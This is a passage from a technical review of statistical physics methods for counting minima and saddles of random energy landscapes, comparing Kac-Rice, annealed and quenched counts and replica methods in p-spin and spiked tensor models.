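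The average can also be reliable where we would expect it to mislead. In *Complexity of Energy Barriers in Mean-Field Glassy Systems*, Ros, Biroli and Cammarota (2018) fixed one minimum of the pure model and counted the critical points at a given distance from it. These points are all correlated with the chosen minimum, and therefore with each other, so the physicists expected the typical and average numbers to differ. To their surprise, the two numbers grow at the same rate, which they could only learn by doing the quenched calculation.

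### What a signal changes

The annealed complexity of the model with a signal, at energy density $\epsilon$ and overlap $q$ with the signal, is

$$\Sigma_{\rm ann}=\tfrac12\log\!\big[2e(p-1)(1-q^2)\big]+I(y)-\Big(\epsilon+\frac{rq^k}{k}\Big)^2-\frac{r^2q^{2k-2}(1-q^2)}{p},$$

where $I$ is the semicircle average from the pure model and

$$y=\epsilon\sqrt{\frac p{p-1}}+\frac{(p/k-1)\,r\,q^k}{\sqrt{p(p-1)}}.$$

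On the equator the argument for the pure model still works, and Ros notes that the quenched and annealed complexities coincide there. The argument fails away from the equator. Two random points that each have overlap $q$ with the signal have an overlap of about $q^2$ with each other, because both lean towards the signal. Their energies and gradients are therefore correlated, and the noise must cancel a pull in the same direction at both points for them to be minima. Noise that happens to help cancel this pull at one point will also help cancel it at many others.

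The resulting error in the complexity is small, but so is the complexity itself near the bottom of a landscape. For $p=3$, $k=1$ and $r=0.5$, the equations of Ros and colleagues put the deepest minima of a typical landscape at energy density $-1.3056$ and overlap 0.449. The quenched complexity is zero there, but the annealed formula gives about 0.0008 and stays positive down to energies below $-1.307$. Between these two energies, the average number of minima grows exponentially with $N$, although a typical landscape contains none. For $N=10{,}000$, the exponential factor of the average is about 2,000 at $-1.3056$.

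### Counting several critical points at once

The replicated Kac-Rice method starts from $\mathbb E[\mathcal N^n]$ for whole numbers $n$. Because $\mathcal N^n$ counts lists of $n$ critical points, the formula now has an integral over $n$ positions on the sphere:

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal N^n]=\int \prod_{a=1}^n dx^a\;\,p(\text{all gradients }0,\ \text{all energies }N\epsilon)\;\;\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{a=1}^n|\det\nabla^2H(x^a)|\Big].$$

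Each position must have overlap $q$ with the signal, and the last average is conditional on all $n$ points being critical points of the required energy. The landscape is Gaussian and its only preferred direction is the signal, so the integrand depends on the $Nn$ coordinates only through $q$ and the overlaps $Q_{ab}$ between the points. Ros and colleagues assume replica symmetry, so a single number $Q$ replaces all the $Q_{ab}$, and three factors remain.

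The volume factor measures how many ways there are to place $n$ points at overlap $q$ with the signal and $Q$ with each other. For integers $n\ge2$, it is largest at $Q=q^2$, where the points overlap with each other only because they all overlap with the signal.

The joint density of the gradients and energies takes the most work to compute. Along any direction perpendicular to the signal and to all the points, the gradients at two points have correlation $Q^{p-1}$, which is 0.12 for $p=3$ and $Q=0.35$. In the few remaining directions the correlations are more complicated, and finding the density requires inverting a covariance matrix with $Nn$ rows. The calculation is feasible because only three vectors of length $Nn$ matter. The first lists the positions of all the points, the second repeats the signal $n$ times, and the third holds, for each point, the sum of the other points. The covariance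 matrix maps any linear combination of these vectors to another, so inverting a $3 \times 3$ matrix is enough.

To exponential accuracy, the average of the product of the determinants is the product of their averages, even though the $n$ Hessians are correlated. Requiring the other points to be critical alters only about $n$ rows and columns of each Hessian, too few to move the semicircle. Rare deformations of the semicircle do not matter either, as in the count of single points. Each point therefore contributes the same $I(y)$ as in the annealed formula.

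Collecting the terms proportional to $n$ as $n\to0$ gives the quenched complexity

$$\Sigma=\tfrac12\log[2e(p-1)]+I(y)+\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{1-Q}{1-Q^{p-1}}-\frac{q^2-Q}{1-Q}-\frac{Q^{p-1}}{1-Q^{p-1}}\right]-K(Q).$$

Here $K(Q)$ measures how unlikely it is that every copy has the required energy and that the signal's gradient is cancelled at every copy. We evaluate the expression at its stationary point in $Q$. For $n$ between zero and one, the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, is negative, so the replica rule is to take the $Q$ that minimizes $\Sigma$, whereas an ordinary integral would be dominated by the $Q$ that maximizes it.

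At $Q=0$, $K$ equals the two subtracted terms of the annealed formula. We would get the annealed formula by setting $Q=q^2$ in the volume terms and $Q=0$ everywhere else. A single value of $Q$ can do both only if $q=0$, which is why the two complexities agree on the equator. At the deepest minima of the example with $r=0.5$, the solution is $Q=0.35$, well above $q^2=0.20$, so typical minima near the bottom of the landscape are closer together than their shared alignment with the signal would make them.

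Solving the equation for $Q$ once is enough for every value of $k$. The signal term affects whether a point at overlap $q$ is critical only through its slope, $rq^{k-1}$. A critical point at overlap $q$ is therefore also a critical point of the model with $k=1$ and signal strength $rq^{k-1}$, at a shifted energy. For example, critical points at $q=0.5$ in the spiked tensor model with $r=2$ correspond to critical points at the same overlap in the model with $k=1$ and $r=0.5$. Their stability can differ between the two models because the curvature of the signal term depends on $k$.

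### How the two counts come together again

As the signal grows, the typical minima crowd together. For $p=3$ and $k=1$, the overlap between copies at the bottom of the landscape is 0.35 at $r=0.5$ and about 0.81 at $r=1$. It reaches 1 at

$$r_c=\sqrt{\frac{p(p-2)}2}\;\Big(\frac{p-1}{p-2}\Big)^{(k-1)/2},$$

which is 1.225 here. At that strength the minima in this region have merged into one, with overlap $\sqrt{(p-2)/(p-1)}$ with the signal, and every copy sits on it. If a landscape has exactly one minimum, every power of the count equals one, and it makes no difference whether we average before or after taking the logarithm. The annealed complexity at the energy of the deepest typical minima follows suit, falling from about 0.0008 at $r=0.5$ to less than 0.0002 at $r=1$ and zero at $r_c$. For stronger signals the annealed formula is exactly zero at the energy and overlap of the isolated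 minimum.

An annealed count is therefore correct on the equator and at an isolated minimum. Ros and colleagues use $r_{\rm 1ST}$ for the signal strength at which the deepest minimum leaves the equator, because the overlap jumps there as in a first-order phase transition. Above this strength, the global minimum carries information about the signal. Whether the annealed count gives the correct $r_{\rm 1ST}$ depends on the landscape near the signal at that strength.

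| Model | Deepest minimum leaves the equator ($r_{\rm 1ST}$) | High-overlap minimum becomes isolated ($r_c$) |
|---|---|---|
| $p=3$, $k=3$ | 2.559 | 2.449 |
| $p=4$, $k=3$ | 2.256 | 3 |
| $p=8$, $k=3$ | 1.594 | 5.715 |

In the spiked tensor model, where $k=p$, the minimum near the signal is isolated as soon as it appears. For $p=3$ it appears at $r=2.449$, with overlap 0.71 and energy density $-1.155$, above the $-1.172$ of the deepest minima on the equator. The two energies are equal at $r=2.559$, where the isolated minimum has overlap 0.80. The annealed formula is exact both at the isolated minimum and for the deepest minima on the equator, so it gives the correct $r_c$ and $r_{\rm 1ST}$, even though it is wrong at intermediate overlaps for $r$ below $r_c$.

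For $p=4$ and $k=3$ the order is reversed. A second group of low-lying minima forms away from the equator at $r\approx2.01$. At $r=2.256$ the deepest of them, at overlap 0.61, drops below the deepest equatorial minimum, which has energy density $-1.2686$. That region still has exponentially many minima, until $r=3$. The annealed formula already allows minima with energy $-1.2686$ near overlap 0.62 at $r\approx2.19$, so it predicts that the global minimum switches to the signal side at a value of $r$ about 3% too low. The extra deep minima come from a few exceptional landscapes whose noise happens to favour the signal's side. For $p=8$ the rugged stretch runs from $r=1.594$ to $r=5.715$, and throughout it only the quenched count describes the minima around the best solution.

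The stability of a typical critical point can also depend on $Q$, because requiring the other copies to be critical points changes a few rows of the Hessian and can move its outlier. This dependence disappears on the equator too. For $p=3$ and $k=2$, Ros and colleagues find from the annealed calculation alone that the last minima on the equator turn into saddles at $r\approx2.06$.

### The typical count needs an assumption too

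The quenched formula above assumes replica symmetry. Ros and colleagues expect this assumption to be accurate because the deepest states of their model need only one step of replica symmetry breaking. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan explain the connection in *How to count in hierarchical landscapes*. In the replica free energy, the innermost overlap is between two configurations in the same state. A critical point is a single configuration, so this level is missing when we count critical points. If the deepest states of a landscape need $k$ steps, the critical points near the bottom need $k-1$, so replica symmetry holds there when $k=1$.

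Kent-Dobias and Kurchan study landscapes that have no signal and whose deepest states need more than one step of replica symmetry breaking. They add p-spin energies with different $p$, so the covariance of the energy is $Nf(Q)$ for a polynomial $f$. In the pure model, $f(Q)=Q^p/2$ and the energy of a critical point fixes the centre of the semicircle formed by its Hessian's eigenvalues. In a mixture, the energy and the centre can vary separately, so minima and saddles with many downhill directions coexist at the same energy. The complexity then depends on both the energy and the centre. The annealed count is still exact if $1/\sqrt{f''(Q)}$ is convex, and one can check this before doing any replica calculation.

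The solution uses three matrices in place of the single overlap matrix. One contains the overlaps between the copies, and the other two describe how critical points move, and how their number changes, when we perturb the landscape slightly. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan assume that all three have the nested block structure of Parisi's solution, with the same block sizes. The equations are hard to solve numerically because a solver converges only from a starting point close to the answer. At the lowest energy, the parameters match those of the known solution for the deepest states, so they start the solver there and move in small steps to other energies and curvatures.

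Their first example has $f(Q)=\frac12\big(Q^3+\frac1{16}Q^{16}\big)$, a 3-spin landscape with a weak 16-spin term. Its deepest states need two steps, so its critical points need one. If we assume replica symmetry instead, the copies come out orthogonal and the result is the annealed count. That count has the last minima at an energy density of about $-1.2879$ and the last saddles at about $-1.2889$. This is impossible, because the lowest point of a smooth function on a sphere is a minimum. Both values also lie below the true ground state. With one step of symmetry breaking the contradiction disappears, and Kent-Dobias and Kurchan, in *Unveiling the complexity of hierarchical energy landscapes*, list the energies at which the landscape changes character:

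| Energy density | What changes there |
|---|---|
| −0.886029 | highest energy at which any critical points, here saddles with many downhill directions, need 1RSB |
| −1.273887 | the most common critical points need 1RSB below this energy |
| −1.287575 | minima outnumber saddles below this energy |
| −1.287605527 | the last saddles and marginal minima |
| −1.287605530 | the deepest minima |

The energy interval that contains only minima is $3\times10^{-9}$ wide. Minima outnumber saddles over an interval of $3\times10^{-5}$ here, compared with 0.017 in the pure model with $p=3$. Counting saddles requires replica symmetry breaking up to much higher energies than counting minima, which requires it only very close to the ground state.

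Replica symmetry breaking shows up in the overlap between pairs of critical points. If we draw two at random with the same energy and curvature, they are almost always orthogonal under replica symmetry. With one step of replica symmetry breaking, there is a positive probability that they have a particular nonzero overlap, and we can picture the critical points as grouped into a few large regions, each containing exponentially many of them.

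Kent-Dobias and Kurchan show how this can arise by weakly coupling two independent pure models and fixing only their total energy. If the models have $p=3$ and $p=4$, with $N$ variables each, the 3-spin model runs out of critical points first as the total energy falls. It freezes into a handful of minima at $-1.1717$, while the 4-spin model still has a complexity of about 0.048. Each of these minima then pairs with about $e^{0.048N}$ critical points of the 4-spin model. Two joint critical points drawn at random therefore have a fair chance of sharing the same 3-spin minimum, in which case their overlap is about one half. An annealed calculation does not account for the freezing. It would let the 3-spin model continue to energies where its complexity is negative, because the 4-spin model's positive complexity more than offsets it.

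Their other example, $f(Q)=\frac12\big(Q^2+\frac1{16}Q^4\big)$, needs full RSB, which they approximate with up to 20 nested levels. Saddles outnumber minima at every energy above the ground state, which lies at $-1.059384$. The annealed count fails in the same way here, placing the last minima at about $-1.05944$ and the last saddles at about $-1.05948$. These errors are in the fifth decimal place, but they reverse the order in which minima and saddles disappear.

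Nobody has proved that the nested arrangement is the right one for these counts. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan's main evidence for it is that their complexity reaches zero at exactly the ground-state energy given by Parisi's solution, which is derived from a free energy without counting critical points.

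## How does the replica method count minima?

The ground-state energy that Kent-Dobias and Kurchan used as a check comes from a free energy, which at low temperature depends only on the deepest states. In the pure p-spin model with $p=3$ and $N=1000$, a minimum at the threshold lies 17 units of energy above the deepest one. At temperature 0.1 its Boltzmann weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{170}$, but there are only about $e^{13}$ times as many minima at the threshold. They therefore contribute almost nothing to the ordinary free energy. To count the higher minima, we need a weight that falls off more slowly with energy.

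### Several copies in one valley

*The Structural Glass Transition and the Entropy of the Metastable States* (Monasson, 1995) introduced a way to obtain such a weight. Physicists separate the two states of a magnet by applying a weak field that points up or down. A glass has too many states for this, in directions that nobody knows in advance, so Monasson used a second configuration, the guide, as the field. The system is weakly attracted to the guide, and its free energy is low when the guide is at the bottom of a valley. Monasson then let the guide vary too, with that free energy as its energy and an inverse temperature $\beta m$ that can differ from the system's $\beta$. When $m$ is a whole number, one can integrate out the guide exactly, which leaves $m$ copies of the system with a weak attraction between them.

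The attraction has to be switched off at the end, but only after the system size $N$ goes to infinity. *Dynamical transition of glasses* (2011) explains that the copies then stay confined to the same state. In models such as the p-spin, they cannot separate because the barriers between valleys grow with $N$.

If valley $a$ has free energy $f_a$ per variable, one copy inside it contributes $e^{-\beta N f_a}$ to the partition function and $m$ copies contribute $e^{-\beta mNf_a}$. Summing over valleys gives

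$$Z_m\approx\sum_a e^{-\beta mNf_a}\approx\int df\;e^{N[\Sigma(f)-\beta m f]},$$

where $\Sigma(f)$ is the complexity of valleys with free energy $f$. The temperature inside each valley is still $1/\beta$, but the preference for low valleys now depends on $\beta m$. With $m$ below one, the sum gives more weight to higher and more numerous valleys than the ordinary partition function does. As in the replica trick, we derive the formula for whole $m$ and then let $m$ vary continuously.

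For large $N$ one value of $f$ dominates the integral, namely the one at which the slope of $\Sigma$ equals $\beta m$. If we define $\phi$ by $Z_m=e^{-\beta mN\phi}$, the free energy and number of the selected valleys follow from derivatives:

$$f=\frac{\partial(m\phi)}{\partial m},\qquad \Sigma=\beta m^2\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial m}.$$

This is the Legendre transform that turns a free energy into an entropy in ordinary thermodynamics, applied to valleys instead of configurations. *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023) uses the same transform to count the states of magnets whose spins are vectors. The copies here serve a different purpose from the $n$ copies of the replica trick, which are used only to average a logarithm. The review *Glasses and replicas* (2009) states that "replicas have nothing to do with computing the logarithm of a partition function".

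We still need both kinds of copy for a random landscape, because we want $\log Z_m$ for a typical draw. Raising $Z_m$ to the power $n$ gives $n$ groups of $m$ copies, with overlap $q_1$ inside a group and $q_0$ between groups, which is the 1RSB arrangement. Monasson thus recovered the usual 1RSB free energy, except that $m$ can vary. For years physicists had chosen the $m$ at which this free energy is stationary, without a clear idea of what the condition meant. Since $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\partial\phi/\partial m$, the condition sets $\Sigma=0$, which selects the deepest valleys.

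In the pure $p$-spin model with $p=3$ at temperature $T$, a nonzero overlap $q$ between copies in one valley has to satisfy $q(1-q)=2T^2/3$ when $m=1$. Since $q(1-q)$ is at most $\frac14$, there is no solution above $T=0.612$. At that temperature $q$ jumps from zero to 0.5 and the complexity jumps from zero to 0.0132. The ordinary free energy shows no transition there, because each valley has a higher free energy than the whole system and the number of valleys exactly offsets the difference. Monasson called the states hidden for this reason. As the temperature falls further, the complexity shrinks and reaches zero at $T=0.586$. Below this point $m=1$ would give a negative complexity, so $m$ has to fall below one. Ros and colleagues found that the same two temperatures fix the transitions of the spiked tensor model. The signal strengths $r_c=2.449$ and $r_{\rm 1ST}=2.559$ are $p/2$ divided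 by 0.612 and by 0.586.

### The pure p-spin model at zero temperature

To count minima of the energy rather than valleys at some temperature, we let $\beta$ go to infinity. The overlap $q_1$ then tends to one and $m$ to zero, but two combinations stay finite:

$$\chi=\beta(1-q_1),\qquad \mu=\beta m.$$

The product $\mu$ is the weight on energy, so it determines which minima dominate. To interpret $\chi$, consider two copies at temperature $T$ in the same valley. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each copy's position fluctuates with variance $T/\lambda$. These fluctuations lower the overlap between the copies from one to $1-T\langle1/\lambda\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote an average over the Hessian's eigenvalues, so $\chi=\langle1/\lambda\rangle$. It also measures how far the minimum moves under a small force, and physicists call it the response inside a state.

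Without a signal, different groups of copies are orthogonal, $q_0=0$, and a single group is enough. The averaging formula for the replica method contains a sum of $Q_{ab}^p$ over all pairs of copies, which for one group has $m$ terms equal to one and $m(m-1)$ terms equal to $q_1^p$. The volume available to $m$ copies with these overlaps contributes half the logarithm of the determinant of $Q$. Together they give

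$$\frac1N\log\mathbb E[Z_m]=\frac{\beta^2}4\Big[m+m(m-1)q_1^p\Big]+\frac12\log\Big[(1-q_1)^{m-1}(1-q_1+mq_1)\Big],$$

up to a constant times $m$, which vanishes at zero temperature. Substituting $q_1=1-\chi/\beta$ and $m=\mu/\beta$ and letting $\beta$ grow, we find

$$\phi(\mu)=-\frac{p\chi+\mu}{4}-\frac1{2\mu}\log\Big(1+\frac\mu\chi\Big).$$

The overlap $q_1$ has to make this expression stationary, which means setting its derivative with respect to $\chi$ to zero. The result is an equation for $\chi$, and the derivatives with respect to $\mu$ then give the energy density $E$ and the complexity:

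$$\chi(\chi+\mu)=\frac2p,\qquad E=-\frac{p\chi+\mu}2,\qquad \Sigma=-\frac{\mu^2}4+\frac12\log\Big(1+\frac\mu\chi\Big)-\frac{\mu}{2(\chi+\mu)}.$$

For $p=3$, we can choose any $\mu$, solve a quadratic equation for $\chi$, and then compute the energy density and the complexity. At $\mu=0.577$, the solution is $\chi=0.577$, which gives an energy density of $-2\times0.577=-1.1547$ and a complexity of $-0.0833+0.3466-0.25=0.0132$.

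| $\mu$ | $\chi$ | Energy density | Complexity | What the solution describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 0.679 | −1.17 | 0.0072 | nothing, the solution is unstable |
| 0.577 | 0.577 | −1.1547 | 0.0132 | threshold states |
| 0.746 | 0.525 | −1.16 | 0.0096 | minima |
| 0.868 | 0.491 | −1.17 | 0.0015 | minima |
| 0.884 | 0.486 | −1.1717 | 0 | the deepest minima |
| 1 | 0.457 | −1.186 | −0.0137 | nothing, no minima lie this low |

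The complexities at the threshold, at $-1.16$ and at $-1.17$ match those from the Kac-Rice formula. The value $\mu=0.884$ at the bottom also appeared earlier, as the slope $c\approx0.88$ in Subag and Zeitouni's correction to the lowest energy of a finite landscape.

The table also shows how $\mu$ balances the number of minima against their depth. At $N=10{,}000$ there are about $e^{118}$ times as many minima near the threshold as near $E=-1.17$. With $\mu=0.868$, however, the weight $e^{-\mu NE}$ favours lower energies strongly enough that the minima near $-1.17$ contribute around three million times as much to the sum as those near the threshold.

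A signal adds two unknowns, the overlap with the signal and the overlap $q_0$ between different minima. This case is a harder test because the annealed count is wrong. For $p=3$, $k=1$ and $r=0.5$, solving the 1RSB equations of Ros and colleagues with $\Sigma=0$ gives $\chi=0.55$ and $\mu=0.53$. The deepest minima have energy density $-1.3056$, overlap 0.449 with the signal, and overlap $q_0=0.35$ with each other. The quenched Kac-Rice calculation gives the same three numbers, with $Q$ in place of $q_0$.

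### Why the two counts agree

The two calculations treat each minimum differently. In the Kac-Rice formula, the Hessian's determinant makes each critical point count as one. The replica method never imposes a zero gradient. It integrates $e^{-\beta H}$ over the whole neighbourhood of each minimum, so a wide minimum contributes more than a narrow one. Near a minimum of energy $NE$ with Hessian $K$, one copy contributes

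$$e^{-\beta NE}\Big(\frac{2\pi}\beta\Big)^{N/2}(\det K)^{-1/2},$$

and $m$ copies contribute the $m$-th power of this. With $m=\mu/\beta$, the energy factor becomes $e^{-\mu NE}$. The exponent of the other two factors is proportional to $N\log(\beta)/\beta$ at most, which vanishes as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Every minimum therefore counts once, whatever its width. At positive temperature this cancellation fails, and the method counts valleys by free energy, which includes their width.

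We can also check the agreement on the formulas themselves. The derivative of the Kac-Rice complexity with respect to the energy contains the derivative of the semicircle average $I$, which is an average of inverse eigenvalues. In terms of $\chi$ the slope comes out as

$$\frac{d\Sigma}{d\epsilon}=-2\epsilon-p\chi.$$

The slope of the complexity in the replica calculation is $\mu$ by construction, and $E=-(p\chi+\mu)/2$ rearranges to $\mu=-2E-p\chi$. The two curves have the same slope at every energy and the same value at the threshold, so they coincide.

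Two properties of the pure model make this possible. First, the slope of its complexity falls steadily from 0.884 at the lowest energy to 0.577 at the threshold, so each energy in between has its own $\mu$ and the Legendre transform recovers the complexity at all of them. If the slope rose somewhere, some energies would never dominate the sum, and the method would miss them. Second, typical minima below the threshold have a Hessian spectrum that stays above zero, so the copies remain in a well-defined valley.

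### The replicon

One of the table's solutions has energy density $-1.17$ and complexity 0.0072, almost five times the correct value. It satisfies the same equations as the correct solution, so something else has to exclude it. The 1RSB calculation assumes that all copies in a group have the same overlap, and we have to check that small departures from this arrangement do not grow. The replicon is the eigenvalue that decides this. Ros and colleagues give it for the spherical model as

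$$\Lambda=\frac{2}{(1-q_1)^2}-\beta^2p(p-1)q_1^{p-2}.$$

The positive term comes from the volume available to the copies, which is largest when they are spread evenly. The negative term comes from the attraction that the shared landscape induces between them, which favours splitting the group into tighter subgroups. At zero temperature $\Lambda/\beta^2=2/\chi^2-p(p-1)$, and the arrangement is stable when

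$$\chi^2<\frac2{p(p-1)}.$$

For $p=3$ the limit is $\chi=0.577$. The solutions at $\mu=0.746$, 0.868 and 0.884 satisfy the condition, but the one at $\mu=0.302$ does not, because its $\chi$ of 0.679 is above the limit.

The condition on the overlaps is also a condition on the Hessian. If we measure curvature per unit of $x$, the semicircle at energy density $\epsilon$ has its centre at $-p\epsilon$ and half-width $\sqrt{2p(p-1)}$, which are Pacco's values divided by $\sqrt2$. The average of $1/\lambda$ over this semicircle satisfies

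$$\frac1\chi+\frac{p(p-1)}2\chi=-p\epsilon,$$

so its lower edge is a perfect square:

$$\lambda_-=\left(\frac1{\sqrt\chi}-\sqrt{\frac{p(p-1)\chi}{2}}\right)^2.$$

The lower edge of the spectrum reaches zero exactly when $\chi^2=2/(p(p-1))$, where the replicon $\Lambda$ vanishes. This is because $\Lambda/\beta^2=2/\langle1/\lambda^2\rangle$ in this model. When the edge is at zero, the density of eigenvalues near it grows like $\sqrt\lambda$, so the average of $1/\lambda$ is finite but the average of $1/\lambda^2$ is infinite, which makes the replicon zero.

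The perfect square also explains the false solution. At a given energy, the equation for $\chi$ is quadratic and has two roots, which are 0.491 and 0.679 at an energy of $-1.17$. Both give the same semicircle and the same positive edge, about 0.046, but only the smaller root is the average of $1/\lambda$. Checking that the edge is positive therefore can't distinguish the two roots, but checking the sign of the replicon can.

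As $\mu$ decreases from 0.884, the energy rises until the replicon reaches zero, and for smaller $\mu$ it would fall again along the unstable branch. The highest energy that the method can reach is therefore the threshold. To go there directly, we replace the usual condition $\Sigma=0$ with $\Lambda=0$. The equation for $\chi$ then gives $\mu=(p-2)\chi$, and the energy and complexity become

$$E=-\sqrt{\frac{2(p-1)}p},\qquad \Sigma=\frac12\log(p-1)-\frac{p-2}p.$$

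These are the threshold energy and Auffinger and colleagues' complexity for all minima together. Physicists call $\Lambda=0$ the marginality condition. Monasson notes that they had already used it, with an equilibrium partition function that contains no dynamics, to compute the temperature at which the relaxation of spin glasses slows down drastically.

### The Hessian at the global minimum

The replica method can also give the Hessian's spectrum directly. In *Hessian spectrum at the global minimum of high-dimensional random landscapes*, Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2018) did this for the landscape Fyodorov studied in 2004, a random potential inside a quadratic bowl of curvature $\kappa$. The covariance of the potential at two points $u$ and $u'$ is $N\,B\big(|u-u'|^2/2N\big)$, so the function $B$ determines how quickly correlations fall off with distance.

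They averaged the Hessian's resolvent, a function that determines the density of eigenvalues, over the Boltzmann distribution and then lowered the temperature to zero, so that only the deepest minimum contributed. The calculation uses two sets of replicas. One replaces the resolvent with Gaussian integrals, and the other handles the normalisation $1/Z$. For large $N$ the two sets decouple, and the overlaps come from the same equations as in the ordinary free-energy calculation. The spectrum is always a semicircle of half-width $2\sqrt{B''(0)}$, and only its centre depends on whether and how replica symmetry breaks.

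| Landscape | Replica solution | Lower edge of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| steep bowl, $\kappa>\kappa_c$ | RS | $(\kappa-\kappa_c)^2/\kappa$, positive |
| shallow bowl, short-range correlations | 1RSB | positive, shrinks as $(\kappa_c-\kappa)^4$ near $\kappa_c$ |
| shallow bowl, logarithmic correlations | 1RSB | zero |
| shallow bowl, long-range power-law correlations | full RSB | zero |

The critical curvature $\kappa_c=\sqrt{B''(0)}$ is the one at which Fyodorov found that the complexity vanishes. In the 1RSB phase the lower edge is again a perfect square,

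$$\lambda_-=\left(\frac1{\sqrt\chi}-\sqrt{B''(0)\,\chi}\right)^2,$$

with $B''(0)$ where the p-spin model has $p(p-1)/2$.

The gap on the 1RSB side can be positive but hard to detect. For $B(q)=e^{-q}$, which gives $\kappa_c=1$, the lower edge of the semicircle is at 0.033 for $\kappa=1.2$. At $\kappa=0.8$, solving Fyodorov and Le Doussal's equations gives a lower edge of about 0.00002, while the half-width is 2 in both cases. At any size a computer can handle, random fluctuations of the lowest eigenvalue would hide such a small gap, and the minimum would look marginal.

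The type of symmetry breaking depends on the sign of $\frac32B'''(q)^2-B''(q)B''''(q)$. If this quantity is positive for all $q$, the shallow bowl needs only 1RSB. If it is negative for all $q$, the bowl needs full RSB. It vanishes everywhere only for logarithmic correlations, which explains why that case combines a 1RSB solution with a gapless spectrum. Differentiating $1/\sqrt{B''}$ twice shows that this function is convex exactly when the quantity is positive. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan use the same convexity test, with $f$ in place of $B$, to decide whether the annealed count is exact.

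Under full RSB, the nested groups of copies extend down to arbitrarily close configurations, so even the global minimum has directions in which the surface is almost flat. A gapless spectrum at the global minimum is a common sign of full RSB but not proof of it, as the logarithmic case shows.

### What mathematicians have proved

For the pure p-spin model, rigorous Kac-Rice results confirm the replica count below the threshold. Learning losses are harder to analyze, and the proofs so far concern the lowest value of the loss. In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) proved the replica-symmetric formula for the global minimum of losses that depend on each data point only through the product $x_i\cdot\theta$. Their result assumes Gaussian data and allows non-convex losses.

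The proof bounds the minimum loss from below and above. The lower bound comes from Gordon's inequality, which compares the minimum of a complicated Gaussian function with that of a simpler one. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, note that for a non-convex loss this inequality gives only a lower bound, and the true minimum is generally higher. Vilucchio and colleagues obtain the matching upper bound from approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose average behaviour in high dimension follows a small set of deterministic equations. If the algorithm settles at a point whose loss equals the lower bound, that point must be a global minimum, up to errors that vanish as the dimension grows.

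The theorem requires the loss to grow for large predictions, so that the minimum cannot escape to infinity. It also places a condition on the proximal map. Suppose a model trained without data point $i$ would predict $\omega$ for it. Adding the point to the training set moves the prediction to the $z$ that minimises

$$\ell(z,y_i^*)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ measures how easily the model can change its prediction, much as $\chi$ does for the p-spin model. The proximal map takes $\omega$ to this $z$, and the theorem requires it to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in $\omega$ can produce only a proportionally small change in $z$. For the phase-retrieval penalty with $y^*=1$ and $a=1$, the expression has a single valley in $z$ if $V$ is below $\frac12$. At $V=1$ it has two, and as $\omega$ passes through zero the minimiser jumps from $-0.71$ to $0.71$. In that case an arbitrarily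 small change elsewhere in the data can flip the prediction for this point.

The last condition is that the replica-symmetric solution passes the replicon test. The upper bound relies on this condition because it also makes message passing stable near its fixed point. Where the test fails, message passing does not converge and the theorem does not apply. The proof by Vilucchio and colleagues does not cover replica symmetry breaking, so for losses that fail the test, the theorem does not justify a 1RSB value of the minimum or Monasson's count of the minima above it.

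## Which minima does the replica method miss?

In the pure p-spin model, the replica method gives the right complexity at every energy from the deepest minima up to the threshold. It can fail when there is a signal. Ros and colleagues tested it on the model with $p=4$ and $k=2$, in which the signal lowers the energy density by $rq^2/2$ at overlap $q$ with the signal. At each energy density, they computed the complexity of the most numerous minima, whatever their overlap. They used the replicated Kac-Rice formula and, separately, Monasson's method, which places several copies of the system in the same valley.

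Up to a signal strength of $r\approx0.62$, the deepest minima of this model lie on the equator, and the replica method and the Kac-Rice formula agree at all energies. Above that, the deepest minima move towards the signal, while the most numerous ones stay on the equator. At $r_c=2.449$ the minima nearest the signal merge into a single minimum and its mirror image, and at about $r=3.2$ the last minima on the equator turn into saddles. Ros and colleagues compare the methods at $r=0.9$ and $r=3$, where the replica method fails for different reasons.

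### Minima at the edge of the allowed overlaps

With a signal, the threshold energy depends on the overlap. For $p=4$ and $k=2$ it is

$$\epsilon_{\rm th}(q)=-1.2247-\frac r4\,q^2.$$

When $r < r_c$, whether a critical point is a minimum depends only on the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum. At a fixed energy, minima therefore exist only up to a maximum overlap, which is 0.21 for $r=0.9$ and an energy density of $-1.235$.

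The Kac-Rice calculation gives a complexity $\Sigma(\epsilon,q)$ for each allowed overlap, and the most numerous minima have the largest complexity. Solving both sets of equations at $r=0.9$ gives the following results.

| Energy density | Kac-Rice: overlap | Kac-Rice: complexity | Replica: overlap | Replica: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2843 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| −1.2453 | 0.30 | 0.0345 | 0.30 | 0.0345 |
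| −1.235 | 0.21 | 0.0422 | 0 | 0.0395 |
| −1.2247 | 0 | 0.0493 | 0 | 0.0493 |

The methods agree from the deepest minima up to an energy of about $-1.245$, where the replica complexity drops abruptly from 0.0345 to 0.0282. It then stays below the Kac-Rice complexity until the top of the range. At $-1.235$ the gap is 0.0027, so for $N=10{,}000$ the replica method counts only one in several hundred billion of the minima.

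To see why, we can write Monasson's sum over valleys at zero temperature as an integral over both energy and overlap:

$$Z_m\approx\int d\epsilon\,dq\;e^{N[\Sigma(\epsilon,q)-\mu\epsilon]}.$$

For large $N$ the point with the largest exponent dominates. If that point lies inside the region where minima exist, both derivatives of the exponent vanish there, so $\partial\Sigma/\partial\epsilon=\mu$ and $\partial\Sigma/\partial q=0$. These two conditions are equivalent to the replica equations. Below $-1.245$ the most numerous minima lie inside the region, their Hessian spectrum stays above zero, and the replica equations give their overlap correctly.

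Above $-1.245$, the complexity is still rising with $q$ at the largest allowed overlap, so the most numerous minima have that overlap and are marginal. The condition $\partial\Sigma/\partial q=0$ cannot select these minima because the slope there is not zero. The replica equations also do not determine the largest allowed overlap.

Above an energy of $-1.245$, the replica equations still have a solution with nonzero overlap, but its replicon is negative. Like the false solution in the pure model, it corresponds to the wrong root for the response $\chi$. Its complexity is still nearly correct, which could hide the error. At $-1.2306$ it gives 0.0452, against 0.0453 from Kac-Rice, but it places the minima on the equator when they are at overlap 0.16. Discarding it leaves only the solution at $q=0$, which exists at every energy because the landscape has the same statistics at $q$ and $-q$.

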